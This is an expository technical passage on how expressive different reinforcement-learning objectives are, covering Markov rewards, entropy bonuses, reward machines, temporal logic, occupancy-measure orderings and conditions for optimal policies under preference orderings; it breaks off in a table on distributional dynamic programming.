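Concern about bad outcomes can also conflict with independence. One common measure of risk, *conditional value-at-risk*, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For such objectives, there is often no best policy that depends only on the current state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a running total of past rewards, called *stock*, to the state. A stationary policy that uses the stock is then optimal for many objectives, including conditional value-at-risk. They also trained an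 agent that could reach a range of requested scores in the video game Pong. These results weaken the practical case for independence, since remembering one extra quantity sometimes lets an agent optimize an objective that violates it.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the behavior of a variance-averse agent, which offsets its first reward, to a violation of the fifth axiom. Adding memory to the state can repair that violation and may make the right plan optimal. But a preference based on variance also violates independence, so it still isn't an expected utility, and a larger state can't reproduce the whole preference.

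### Chance and choice

Some objectives value randomness in the policy itself. In *entropy-regularized* learning, the agent gets a bonus for spreading its probability across actions. If $\pi_a$ is the probability of action $a$ and $Q_a$ is its value, the value of a state is

$$V = \sum_a \pi_a Q_a + \frac{1}{\beta} H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a.$$

$H$ is the *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A smaller $\beta$ makes the entropy bonus larger. Independence would require the value to be the average alone, without the bonus. With three actions worth 10 each and $\beta = 1$, choosing each with equal probability is worth about 11.10, although every possible result is worth 10.

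Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the bonus with the axioms by applying independence only to randomness that comes from the environment. In his version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the lotteries are over deterministic plans, so the axioms don't determine how to value a random choice by the agent. He treats the bonus as the value of being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed.

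Further axioms then determine how the agent chooses. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions may depend only on the difference in their values, so adding a third action can't change it. Better actions must also get higher probabilities. Write $\psi(d)$ for the ratio when the values differ by $d$. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so

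$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$. The probability of each action is therefore proportional to $e^{\beta Q_a}$, which is the *softmax* or Boltzmann policy. With only two actions, other rules satisfy the same condition.

These conditions determine the probabilities but not the bonus. To derive the bonus, Pitis also requires that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose if the action were removed, and that improving an action never lower the value of the choice. He also assumes that the environment's lotteries average the values of later choices in the usual way. Together, these assumptions yield exactly the entropy bonus. He concedes that the condition on removing actions is strong and that much of the result depends on it. The axioms don't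 determine $\beta$, and they assume that choosing has value without explaining why.

Under the resulting objective, if rock, paper and scissors have equal values, playing each with probability 1/3 is the only optimal policy. No Markov reward can produce this result.

Discounts above 1 can cause problems here because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. In one of Pitis's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 10 with a discount of 0.5, and a risky action gives a reward of -25 with a discount of 2. The best deterministic policy always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. But if $\beta$ is below about 0.38, the entropy-regularized value has no finite solution. Requiring the far future to stop mattering under every policy removes the problem by excluding cases like this one, in which always taking the risky action makes the future matter more and more.

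The condition on ratios also fails for near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct response about 9%. Grouping similar responses and choosing between groups first can correct this imbalance, but then the ratio between the probabilities of two responses in different groups depends on what else is available.

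## What can other kinds of objective express?

An entropy bonus is one of many ways to depart from Markov rewards. Other objectives drop the discount factor, let the reward depend on earlier steps, apply a function to the return, combine several rewards, or replace the reward with a logical formula. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards, by which rankings of stationary policies each can produce.

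### How to compare two formalisms

For a formalism $X$ and an environment $E$, let $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ be the set of all policy orderings that $X$ can produce in $E$. Formalism $X$ can express formalism $Y$ if

$$\mathrm{Ord}_X(E) \supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E) \quad \text{for every finite environment } E.$$

Proving that $X$ can express $Y$ requires a method for converting every objective in $Y$ into an objective in $X$ that ranks policies the same way. To disprove it, it is enough to find one policy ordering in one environment that $Y$ can express and $X$ can't.

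The method for constructing an objective may use full knowledge of the environment, so by this standard modal tasks are no more expressive than Markov rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well an objective carries over from one environment to another.

The relation "can express" is also a preorder, but on formalisms rather than policies, and it isn't total. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, which form 289 ordered pairs, and determine for every pair whether the first can express all the policy orderings that the second can. It can in 141 pairs, including the 17 that pair a formalism with itself. Some formalisms express exactly the same orderings as others, so the 17 fall into 11 distinct classes.

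### The seventeen formalisms

In the table, $G_i$ and $J_i$ are the return and expected return for the reward function $R_i$. For a policy $\pi$, $d^\pi$ is the occupancy measure and $L_\pi$ is the *trajectory lottery*, the probability distribution over trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The designer may choose any function $f$.

| Basis | Formalism | Score of a policy, or rule for ranking |
|---|---|---|
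| Rewards | Markov Rewards | $\mathbb{E}[G(\xi)]$ |
| | Limit Average Reward | $\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac1N\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$ |
| | Reward Machines | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$, where a finite machine selects $R_t$ |
| | Regularised RL | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \alpha F[\pi(s_t)]\big)\big]$ |
| | Inner Nonlinear Markov Rewards | $\mathbb{E}[f(G(\xi))]$ |
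| | Inner Multi-Objective RL | $\mathbb{E}[f(G_1(\xi), \dots, G_k(\xi))]$ |
| | Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards | $f(J(\pi))$ |
| | Outer Multi-Objective RL | $f(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi))$ |
| | Generalised Outer Multi-Objective RL | Any total preorder on the lists $(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi))$ |
| Trajectories | Linear Temporal Logic | Probability that $\xi$ satisfies a formula |
| | Functions from Trajectories to Reals | $\mathbb{E}[f(\xi)]$ |
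| | Functions from Trajectory Lotteries to Reals | $f(L_\pi)$ |
| | Trajectory Lottery Orderings | Any total preorder on the lotteries $L_\pi$ |
| Occupancy | Functions from Occupancy Measures to Reals | $f(d^\pi)$ |
| | Occupancy Measure Orderings | Any total preorder on the measures $d^\pi$ |
| Policies | Functions from Policies to Reals | Any number for each policy |
| | Policy Orderings | Any total preorder on the policies |

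A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the reward function a finite memory. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. Each transition in the environment can move it to another internal state, and the move determines which reward function applies. For the exclusive-or task, the machine only has to remember the agent's latest action in state 1. It pays 1 whenever the agent takes the opposite action in state 2, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the score is about

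$$4.09\,[\,p(1-q) + q(1-p)\,],$$

so 12 and 21 score 4.09, while 11 and 22 score 0.

*Linear temporal logic* builds statements about whole trajectories out of statements about single transitions. It has "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the temporal operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a formula can require that whenever the vacuum cleaner's bag is full, the machine eventually docks. The formula is true or false for each trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true.

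Regularised RL subtracts a penalty $\alpha F$ from the reward at every step, where $F$ depends on how the policy spreads its probability over the actions in the current state. The entropy bonus is the case where $F$ is minus the entropy and $\alpha = 1/\beta$.

"Inner" and "outer" refer to whether $f$ is applied before or after averaging. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an inner square root ranks the guarantee higher, while an outer square root ranks the gamble higher because $\sqrt{5.5} > \sqrt{5}$. Since a strictly increasing function of $J$ never changes the ranking, Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards can express more than ordinary Markov rewards only when $f$ is flat in places or sometimes falls as the return rises.

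In the two-state example, 14 of the 17 formalisms can rank the four corners in all 75 ways. The other three, Markov Rewards, Limit Average Reward and Regularised RL, can produce only the 17 rankings found earlier. Limit Average Reward gives the same rankings as Markov Rewards because the average reward per step here is $J/10$. Regularised RL does too, because for a deterministic policy its penalty depends only on the action taken, so the designer could put it into the reward function instead.

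Temporal logic can produce all 75 rankings because the environment is random. For example, a formula could always accept policy 22's behaviour, accept policy 21's unless the first two states are both 1, accept policy 12's only if the agent starts in state 1, and never accept policy 11's. The four scores would then be 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 0.

### Different formulas with the same rankings

Subramani and colleagues prove that Inner Nonlinear Markov Rewards and Functions from Trajectories to Reals are equally expressive, even though $f$ receives only the return in the former and the whole trajectory in the latter. In their proof, they choose rewards and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different return.

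The two-state example has eight possible transitions. Suppose the designer numbers them from 0 to 7, uses each transition's number as its reward, and sets $\gamma = 0.1$. A trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 0, 5 and 2 then has a return of 3.052…. The digits of the return list the transitions in order, so the designer can define $f$ to recover the trajectory from the return and give that trajectory any score.

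With $n$ transitions, the rewards $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ and any positive $\gamma$ below $1/n$ work in the same way. If two trajectories first differ at step $s$, their rewards at that step differ by at least 1, which changes the return by at least $\gamma^s$. All later steps together can change it by at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{\gamma^{s+1}}{1-\gamma} < \gamma^s,$$

so they can't cancel the difference. Inner Multi-Objective RL includes the version with one reward and is itself a special case of scoring trajectories, so it belongs to the same class.

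This equivalence has little practical value. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, enough to record about 16 steps of the two-state example. With ten states and four actions there are 400 transitions, and the same number could hold only six steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that in many practical situations it would be reasonable to treat the three formalisms as differing in expressive power, with functions of trajectories the most expressive.

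A second class contains Outer Multi-Objective RL, Functions from Occupancy Measures to Reals and Functions from Trajectory Lotteries to Reals. The proof turns expected returns into an occupancy measure by using one reward function for each transition, which equals 1 on that transition and 0 on all others. The expected return of each function is the expected discounted number of visits to its transition, so the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure.

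The proof also requires that two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure have the same trajectory lottery. A policy's probability of taking an action in a state equals the discounted visits on which the agent takes that action there, divided by all discounted visits to the state. In the two-state example, action 2 accounts for $5p$ of the 5 discounted visits to state 1, so the ratio is $p$. If $\gamma > 0$, the occupancy measure therefore determines the policy in every state the agent can reach, and those probabilities determine the lottery. Conversely, the lottery determines the probability of every transition at every step, and these probabilities determine the occupancy measure.

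The same argument works with a total preorder in place of $f$, so Generalised Outer Multi-Objective RL, Occupancy Measure Orderings and Trajectory Lottery Orderings form a third class. This class adds to the second only the orderings that no numerical score can represent, such as the lexicographic one.

With ten states and four actions, the proof uses 400 reward functions. A designer who knows the transition probabilities could use only 30, one for each state and each action except the last. The designer can calculate the visits for the last action from the others, because the visits to each state must match the agent's starts and arrivals there. In the two-state example, two rewards with returns $p$ and $q$ are enough, but $f$ must still be free to take any form.

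### Orderings that some formalisms miss

Only Functions from Policies to Reals and Policy Orderings can distinguish two policies that differ solely in states the agent never reaches. If no child ever appears, every other formalism ranks a vacuum cleaner that would stop for a child equally with one that wouldn't. However, Functions from Policies to Reals can't express lexicographic orderings, while Generalised Outer Multi-Objective RL can, so neither can express everything the other can.

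Subramani and colleagues single out five formalisms that are lower in the hierarchy and closer to practical use. They conclude that each can express orderings that none of the other four can. Their proofs show that for any two of the five, each can express something the other can't.

| Formalism | Example of an ordering it can express | Example of an ordering it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Average Reward | A choice of route matters only if the agent repeats the trip forever | One route is better than another on a trip the agent makes once |
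| Linear Temporal Logic | All policies that eventually do two things tie, above all others | Three policies in strict order, when each can produce only one trajectory |
| Reward Machines | Exclusive-or | Leaving home with any positive probability is as bad as leaving at once |
| Regularised RL | Tossing a coin is better than either choice | Exclusive-or |
| Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards | A single choice has at least a 50% chance of being A | All policies that eventually do two things tie, above all others |

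Events that happen only at the beginning don't affect an average reward. Suppose a vacuum cleaner goes to its dock either through the hall or across a white carpet, then stays at the dock forever. Any penalty for crossing the carpet has a fixed size, so its contribution to the average over $N$ steps shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, and the two routes always get the same average in the limit. A Markov reward can rank the hall route higher, and so can the formula "never cross the carpet".

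But this limitation also lets average rewards express some orderings that Markov rewards can't. Suppose the machine can take route A or route B to the kitchen, then either stay there for good or keep going back to the start to repeat the trip. An average reward can rank the two routes equally if the machine stays in the kitchen, but rank A higher if it keeps repeating the trip. For a Markov reward to rank them equally when the machine stays, both routes must earn the same amount, so they also rank equally when it repeats the trip. Regularised RL can't express this ordering either, for the same reason.

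Reward machines always give continuous scores. In one of Subramani and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in a state that it can leave but not re-enter. Call the state home, let each step there earn 1, and let $\alpha$ be the probability of leaving at each step:

| $\alpha$ | Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Average reward | Probability of never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
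| 0.001 | 9.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For small $\alpha$, the discounted return stays close to 10 for the same reason that expected return is always continuous. This reasoning applies to every bounded, discounted reward, however much of the past it depends on. Average rewards and temporal logic can distinguish staying forever from every policy that eventually leaves, because they depend on the infinite future without discounting it. But for a machine that will run for only a few years, the discounted return seems closer to what most people would want.

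Temporal logic cannot distinguish more than two levels of preference when nothing is random. Suppose an environment has one state and three actions that all lead back to it. Each deterministic policy produces a single trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so every policy scores 0 or 1 and at least two of the three must tie. Markov rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions rank all three policies strictly.

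Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards cannot express the formula "eventually take action 2 in state 1, and eventually take action 2 in state 2", because $f$ gives the same value to all policies with the same expected return. In the two-state example, the formula is true with probability 1 if $p$ and $q$ are both positive and with probability 0 otherwise. If returns are proportional to $p + q$, the policies (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) tie, although only the second satisfies the formula. Other rewards change the slope of the lines of equal return, but near the corner (0, 0) every such line still meets an edge where $p$ or $q$ is zero.

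### One choice or many

Averaging over trajectories cannot express some objectives that set a threshold on a probability. Suppose the agent chooses once between A and B, and nothing afterwards matters. Alice wants the probability $x$ of choosing A to be at least 1/2, and she doesn't care how far above 1/2 it is. Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards can express this with a reward of 1 for A and a function $f$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2.

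If each trajectory has its own score, a policy's score is

$$x\,f(\text{A}) + (1-x)\,f(\text{B}).$$

If $x = 1$ and $x = 1/2$ tie, then $f(\text{A}) = f(\text{B})$, so $x = 0$ ties with them too. By the same formula, no function of trajectories can rank a coin toss above both certain choices, although an entropy bonus does.

Both arguments depend on the agent making the choice only once. In the two-state example, the agent makes the same two choices repeatedly. By the law of large numbers, the share of its visits to state 1 on which it takes action 2 approaches $p$ with probability 1, and its behaviour in state 2 reveals $q$ in the same way. The infinite trajectory therefore determines the policy with probability 1, so a function of the trajectory can assign any score to each policy. In this environment, Functions from Trajectories to Reals can express everything that Functions from Policies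 to Reals can, including thresholds and bonuses for randomness.

Subramani and colleagues use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to ask whether a designer should want anything beyond functions of trajectories. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, a preference over trajectory lotteries must violate continuity or independence whenever no such function can represent it. Alice's threshold violates independence because she prefers A to B but is indifferent between A and an even mixture of A and B.

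People set targets of this form, such as requiring a service to respond in time in 90% of cases. Many of these targets simplify a preference for as much reliability as the budget allows, which an ordinary expected score can represent. The case for the more expressive formalisms is stronger when Alice cares about the mixture itself, for example because she wants two applicants to have the same chance.

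### Several rewards with a minimum for each

Constraints on several rewards are a more practical way to go beyond a single Markov reward. Miura considers designers who choose Markov rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and a minimum $c_i$ for each, and accept a policy if

$$J_i(\pi) \ge c_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is a special case of Outer Multi-Objective RL, with $f$ equal to 1 when a policy meets every minimum and 0 otherwise.

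Two rewards are enough for the exclusive-or task. In Miura's solution, action 2 earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, action 1 earns nothing, and the minimums are 2 and −8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns in the two-state example are:

| Policy | First return (at least 2) | Second return (at least −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 5 | −5 | Yes |
| 21 | 5 | −5 | Yes |
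| 22 | 10 | −10 | No |

Together, the constraints require between 2 and 8 discounted uses of action 2. Two rewards can express all 14 ways to divide the corners into acceptable and unacceptable policies, while a single reward with one threshold can express 12.

Miura proves that suitable rewards and minimums exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of acceptable policies' occupancy measures. Each minimum corresponds to a flat boundary in the set of occupancy measures, and any policy that misses a minimum is unacceptable. If two policies meet every minimum, so does any policy whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. Conversely, if an unacceptable policy's occupancy measure isn't a weighted average of acceptable ones, a single reward and minimum can exclude that policy while keeping all the acceptable ones. The number of rewards therefore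 need not exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the set of occupancy measures, so it is never an average of others. Several rewards can therefore together specify any set of deterministic policies as acceptable, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. With ten states and four actions, though, the proof's upper bound on the number of rewards needed could exceed a million. Miura doesn't give an algorithm for checking the condition.

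The condition can fail when policies are randomised. The policy (1/2, 1/2) has an occupancy measure halfway between those of 12 and 21, so it meets any set of minimums that they both meet. The reward machine for exclusive-or can accept 12 and 21 and reject (1/2, 1/2), because it gives (1/2, 1/2) a score of about 2.05 and the other two 4.09. Miura's result also concerns only the division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, not the order within each group.

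### Policies with memory

Subramani and colleagues note that all their negative results still hold when policies may depend on history. If a formalism can't express a particular ordering of the stationary policies, it can't express any ordering of a larger set of policies that ranks the stationary ones the same way. Some positive results fail, however, because history-dependent policies can produce different trajectory lotteries with the same occupancy measure.

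The earlier coin toss between 12 and 21 has the same occupancy measure as the policy (1/2, 1/2), so any formalism that uses only occupancy measures or expected Markov returns must rank them equally. The reward machine gives them different values, 4.09 for the coin toss and 2.05 for (1/2, 1/2). Occupancy Measure Orderings can express everything that reward machines can when policies are stationary, but once policies can have memory, each can express objectives that the other cannot.

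Learning algorithms for reward machines commonly let the agent's action depend on the machine's internal state, which summarises part of the past. A comparison limited to stationary policies therefore understates what reward machines can do. Functions from Trajectories to Reals can still express any reward machine's objective, since the machine's return depends only on the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues give only a partial table of results for history-dependent policies and leave the rest open.

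Limit Average Reward also needs a small change to its definition, because the limit may not exist. Suppose the agent takes action 2 for one step, action 1 for two, action 2 for four, and so on, doubling the length each time. If action 2 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Using the lowest value that the average keeps approaching (the limit inferior) would give every policy a score.

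### Restrictions and later work

Many of the positive results allow any $f$, even an uncomputable one. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, a cap on the number of rewards, or a requirement that $f$ be continuous, monotonic or computable. Such restrictions would change the hierarchy. With a continuous $f$, Outer Multi-Objective RL could no longer express the temporal-logic objective "never leave home", because the scores it gives policies would be continuous too. The comparison also assumes a constant discount factor. Rewards whose discount varies from step to step would still count as functions of trajectories, provided their sums converge.

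Expressivity also matters for reward learning, which infers an objective from human judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward. If a person's ranking has the exclusive-or form, no amount of data will make a Markov reward fit it. They cite early work that instead learns reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and average rewards.

Other comparisons sometimes reach different verdicts because they measure something else. Abel and Ho rate average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Each can express orderings that Markov rewards can't, but neither can express all the orderings that Markov rewards can. (Their entry for temporal logic cites work on reward machines, which do include every Markov reward.)

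*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than temporal logic, because they match regular expressions and can't express conditions on infinite sequences. That comparison is about which sequences each can recognise. As ways to rank policies, the two are incomparable, since reward machines can assign many different numbers while a formula is only true or false. Even for recognising sequences, temporal logic can't require something at every second step while leaving the steps in between free, as Pierre Wolper showed in the 1980s. A machine with two internal states can track this.

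*FORM* (2025), one of several recent extensions of reward machines, adds first-order logic, which can make general statements about objects, such as "every room is clean", without listing the rooms. In its experiments, these machines scaled better than traditional ones, sped up learning and transferred more easily between tasks. In any one finite environment, however, an ordinary reward machine can replace each general statement with a list of the transitions that satisfy it. First-order logic therefore makes objectives more compact and easier to reuse, but by Subramani and colleagues' standard it adds no expressive power, because it doesn't enlarge the set of policy orderings that reward machines can express.

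*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) also aim to derive rewards from richer languages. Other researchers have proposed machines with counters or a stack, which have unlimited memory. More memory lets a reward depend on more of the past, but if the rewards are bounded and discounted, the score is still continuous, so these machines can't express "never leave home" either.

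## Does every total preorder have a best policy, and can it be found?

In the two-state example, a total preorder has no best policy if each policy's score is $p$ when $p$ is below 1, and 0 when $p$ equals 1. The ranking is a total preorder because every policy has a score. But any policy with $p$ below 1 ranks below another with $p$ closer to 1 (for example, $p = 0.9$ ranks below $p = 0.95$), and policies with $p = 1$ tie for last with those at $p = 0$.

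A short temporal-logic formula produces this score: "take action 2 on the first visit to state 1, and eventually take action 1 in state 1". A stationary policy meets the first condition with probability $p$. It then meets the second with certainty if $p < 1$ and never if $p = 1$. An agent with memory could always satisfy the formula by taking action 2 on the first visit and action 1 on every later visit. So whether this objective has a best policy depends on which policies the agent may use.

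### Conditions that guarantee a best policy

Every total preorder on a finite set of policies has a best policy. Alice can find one by going through the list and keeping the better of her current favourite and the next policy. By transitivity, her final favourite is at least as good as every other policy. The score above is 0 for all four deterministic policies, so each is best among those four.

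A continuous score on the whole square also has a maximum. Some sequence of policies has scores that approach the highest possible level. Because the square is closed and bounded, a subsequence converges to a policy in the square, and by continuity that policy's score equals that level. Every Markov reward therefore has a best stationary policy in a finite environment. The argument fails without the edges of the square. If the agent must always give both actions some probability, even $J = 10p + 5q$ has no best policy, because moving any allowed policy closer to 22 raises its score.

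A ranking alone does not define "almost best", even though a return of 14.99 seems close enough to 15. Replacing the score $p$ with $p/(1-p)$ for $p < 1$ leaves the first ranking unchanged, but the new scores have no upper limit, so no policy comes close to the top.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The lexicographic ranking has no score at all, and 22 is still its best policy.

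### Dynamic programming with preferences

Dynamic programming finds a best policy by working backwards from the last decision. L. G. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaces the numerical objective with preference relations and gives conditions under which the backward recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. The method suits interactive use, with a person supplying preferences and a computer analysing them. In 1975, Sobel extended the theory to infinite horizons and showed that, in his models, an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* generalizes several of his results.

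Working backwards requires *monotonicity*, which means that if one continuation is at least as good as another, it stays so when the same earlier step is added before both. Deadlines can break this condition. Suppose a robot can finish its trip through the hall, which always takes 5 minutes, or by lift, which takes 1 or 7 minutes with equal probability. With 6 minutes left, the hall guarantees that the robot arrives on time, and the lift gives it an even chance. If an earlier step uses 2 of those minutes, the hall always takes too long but the lift still gives an even chance, so the lift becomes the better choice.

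The monotonicity condition is easy to misapply. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* finds that Kao's procedure for planning a tour with random travel times applies it too short-sightedly, so the procedure can still serve as a heuristic but doesn't guarantee the best tour.

### Best from every history

Colaço Carr and colleagues build on this work with the *Direct Preference Process*. It consists of finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment whose probabilities may depend on the whole history, and a preference over probability distributions on complete trajectories. Mitten had instead assumed a separate set of preferences for each state. In one of their examples, the observations are a user's messages, the actions are a language model's replies, and the user's next message may depend on the entire conversation.

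Let $D^{\pi}(h)$ be the distribution over complete trajectories when history $h$ has already occurred and the agent follows $\pi$ from then on. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if

$$D^{\pi}(h) \succeq D^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every attainable history } h.$$

A history is attainable if some policy could produce it, even if $\pi$ never would. An optimal policy must therefore also respond well to mistakes it would not make.

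Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a total preorder doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. In their counterexample, which is close to the two-state example, the agent starts in state 1 and acts twice, and each next state is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If every trajectory in a distribution begins with state 1, action 1, state 1, the distribution's score is the expected number of times that action 2 occurs. Otherwise the score is the negative of that number.

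| Policy | Score from the start | Score after state 1, action 1, state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never take action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take action 2 only after that history | −0.5 | 1 |

At the start, no policy can guarantee that the second state will be 1, so taking action 2 counts against a policy. Once the special history has occurred, taking action 2 counts in a policy's favour, so no policy is best at both points. If Alice judges policies only from the start, the best policy is never to take action 2, but she would want to change it if the special history occurred.

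The missing condition is *consistency*. For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succeq B \quad \text{implies} \quad \alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \succeq \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C.$$

Consistency is one half of the independence axiom. Mixing two lotteries with a third may turn a preference into a tie, but can't reverse it. The counterexample violates consistency because mixing in a trajectory with a different beginning changes action 2 from good to bad. If the agent chooses only once, the score that drops to 0 at $p = 1$ violates it too. Taking either action with certainty scores 0, so an even mixture of the two should rank no higher, but it scores 1/2.

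Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the preference over attainable trajectories is a consistent total preorder, some deterministic policy is optimal. The proof works backwards:

1. After each history with one action left, compare the distributions that the actions lead to and choose a best one. There are finitely many actions, so one exists.
2. Move back one step. Each action now leads to a mixture of histories whose best continuations are known. By consistency, a worse continuation in any part of the mixture can't improve the whole.
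3. Choose a best action again. Randomizing can't beat it, because by consistency a mixture of distributions is never better than the best of them.
4. Repeat until the first step.

The proof also gives a test for a finished policy. A policy is optimal if, after every attainable history, following it is at least as good as taking any single action and then following it. When a reward $r$ represents the preference, the recursion becomes the *Bellman equation* of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which $V(h)$ is the best expected total reward from history $h$ onwards:

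$$V(h) = \max_a \Big( r(h) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid h, a)\, V(h \cdot a \cdot o) \Big).$$

The proof starts from the last step, so it doesn't apply when there isn't one. Suppose an agent can leave home at any time, leaving at step $n$ is worth $1 - 1/n$, and never leaving is worth 0. Ranking policies by expected value satisfies consistency, but leaving one step later is always better, so there is no best policy, even for an agent with unlimited memory.

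### Optimal policies without a reward

Consistency is weaker than the conditions for a reward, so some objectives have optimal policies but no reward function, not even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example with an unacceptable event $E$, such as an injury. Each trajectory has a utility $u$ greater than some number $\beta$, and a lottery $A$ has the score

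$$\varphi(A) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_A[u] & \text{if } A(E) = 0, \\ \beta e^{A(E)} & \text{if } A(E) > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $A(E)$ is the probability of $E$. They allow any real $\beta$, but the example needs a negative one, since with a positive $\beta$ a higher risk of injury would raise the score. With $\beta = -1$ and utilities of 1 for a clean flat and 0 for a dirty one, the scores are:

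| Lottery | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean flat for certain | 1 |
| Dirty flat for certain | 0 |
| 1% risk of injury, otherwise a clean flat | −1.01 |
| 1% risk of injury, otherwise a dirty flat | −1.01 |
| Injury for certain | −2.72 |

A preorder can rank a clean flat above a dirty one, but rank them equally when both come with a 1% risk of injury. This breaks independence but not consistency. It also breaks continuity, as does giving safety strict priority.

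The requirement to be best from every history is useful here. If a 1% risk is unavoidable at the start, a policy that cleans the flat can tie with one that doesn't. After the danger has passed, cleaning is strictly better, so an optimal policy must clean. If we judged policies only from the start, we might accept a robot that gave up on cleaning as soon as it learned of a tiny risk.

### Agents with limited memory

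An optimal policy may need to use the whole history, but few agents can remember all of it. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider agents that retain only a *feature* of each history, such as the last few observations. If, for each feature at each step, there is an action that is optimal after every attainable history with that feature, then some optimal policy uses only the feature and the number of steps taken.

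Suppose an agent acts once in state 1 and then once in state 2, choosing between actions 1 and 2, and should take a different action each time. If it remembers only the current state, no single action in state 2 is right after both possible first actions. The policy of taking action 1 and then action 2 succeeds every time, but it isn't optimal in the required sense, because it would still take action 2 in state 2 if the first action had somehow been 2. The requirement seems too strict for an agent that reliably follows its own policy, but reasonable for one that sometimes slips or takes over from another agent.

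Colaço Carr and colleagues state that the shared action is also necessary, but that is true only under full independence. If Alice cares only whether success is possible, any positive chance is as good to her as certainty. Her preference is consistent but not fully independent. Tossing a coin in state 2 is optimal for her after either first action, although no single action is optimal after both.

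Colaço Carr and colleagues also give two simpler conditions, since checking every history is rarely practical. First, the preference must depend only on the weighted frequencies with which the agent takes each action with each feature, through a consistent total preorder on those frequencies. Second, the current feature must be enough to predict the next observation and, together with that observation, to determine the next feature. If both conditions hold, there is an optimal policy that uses only features. Markov rewards and lexicographic rankings of several expected returns meet the first condition. They call the second condition strong.

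When both conditions hold, working backwards takes far fewer comparisons than checking every policy. With ten states, four actions and twenty steps, it takes three comparisons for each state at each step, or 600 in total. There are about $10^{120}$ deterministic policies that choose actions based on the state and step.

### Which statistics of the return can dynamic programming optimize?

The robot with a deadline could plan backwards if its state included the time already used. Ávila Pires and colleagues apply this idea to objectives that depend on the distribution of the return. Their stock, the running total of past rewards, starts at a value $c_0$ that the designer chooses and follows the rule

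$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ on, then $c_t + G_t = \gamma^{-t}(c_0 + G_0)$, so the stock and the future return together determine the total.

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one expected value for each state. The distributional version stores the whole distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock, and repeatedly chooses the action whose distribution scores best. It finds the best policy in an environment with a fixed last step if the objective meets two conditions. First, the objective must be consistent over returns, meaning that if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first mixture is at least as good overall. Second, multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ must not reverse a preference.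 Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, there is an environment where choosing greedily can produce a suboptimal policy, even when the agent starts from the optimal distribution.

For discounted tasks without a last step, the guarantee also requires that the score change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the distribution. After $n$ rounds, the score is then within a constant multiple of $\gamma^n$ of the best possible score. The table shows which objectives these results cover when the score is the average of $f(x)$, where $x$ is the return plus the initial stock.

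| Objective | $f(x)$ | With a last step | Discounted, no last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $x$ | Yes | Yes |
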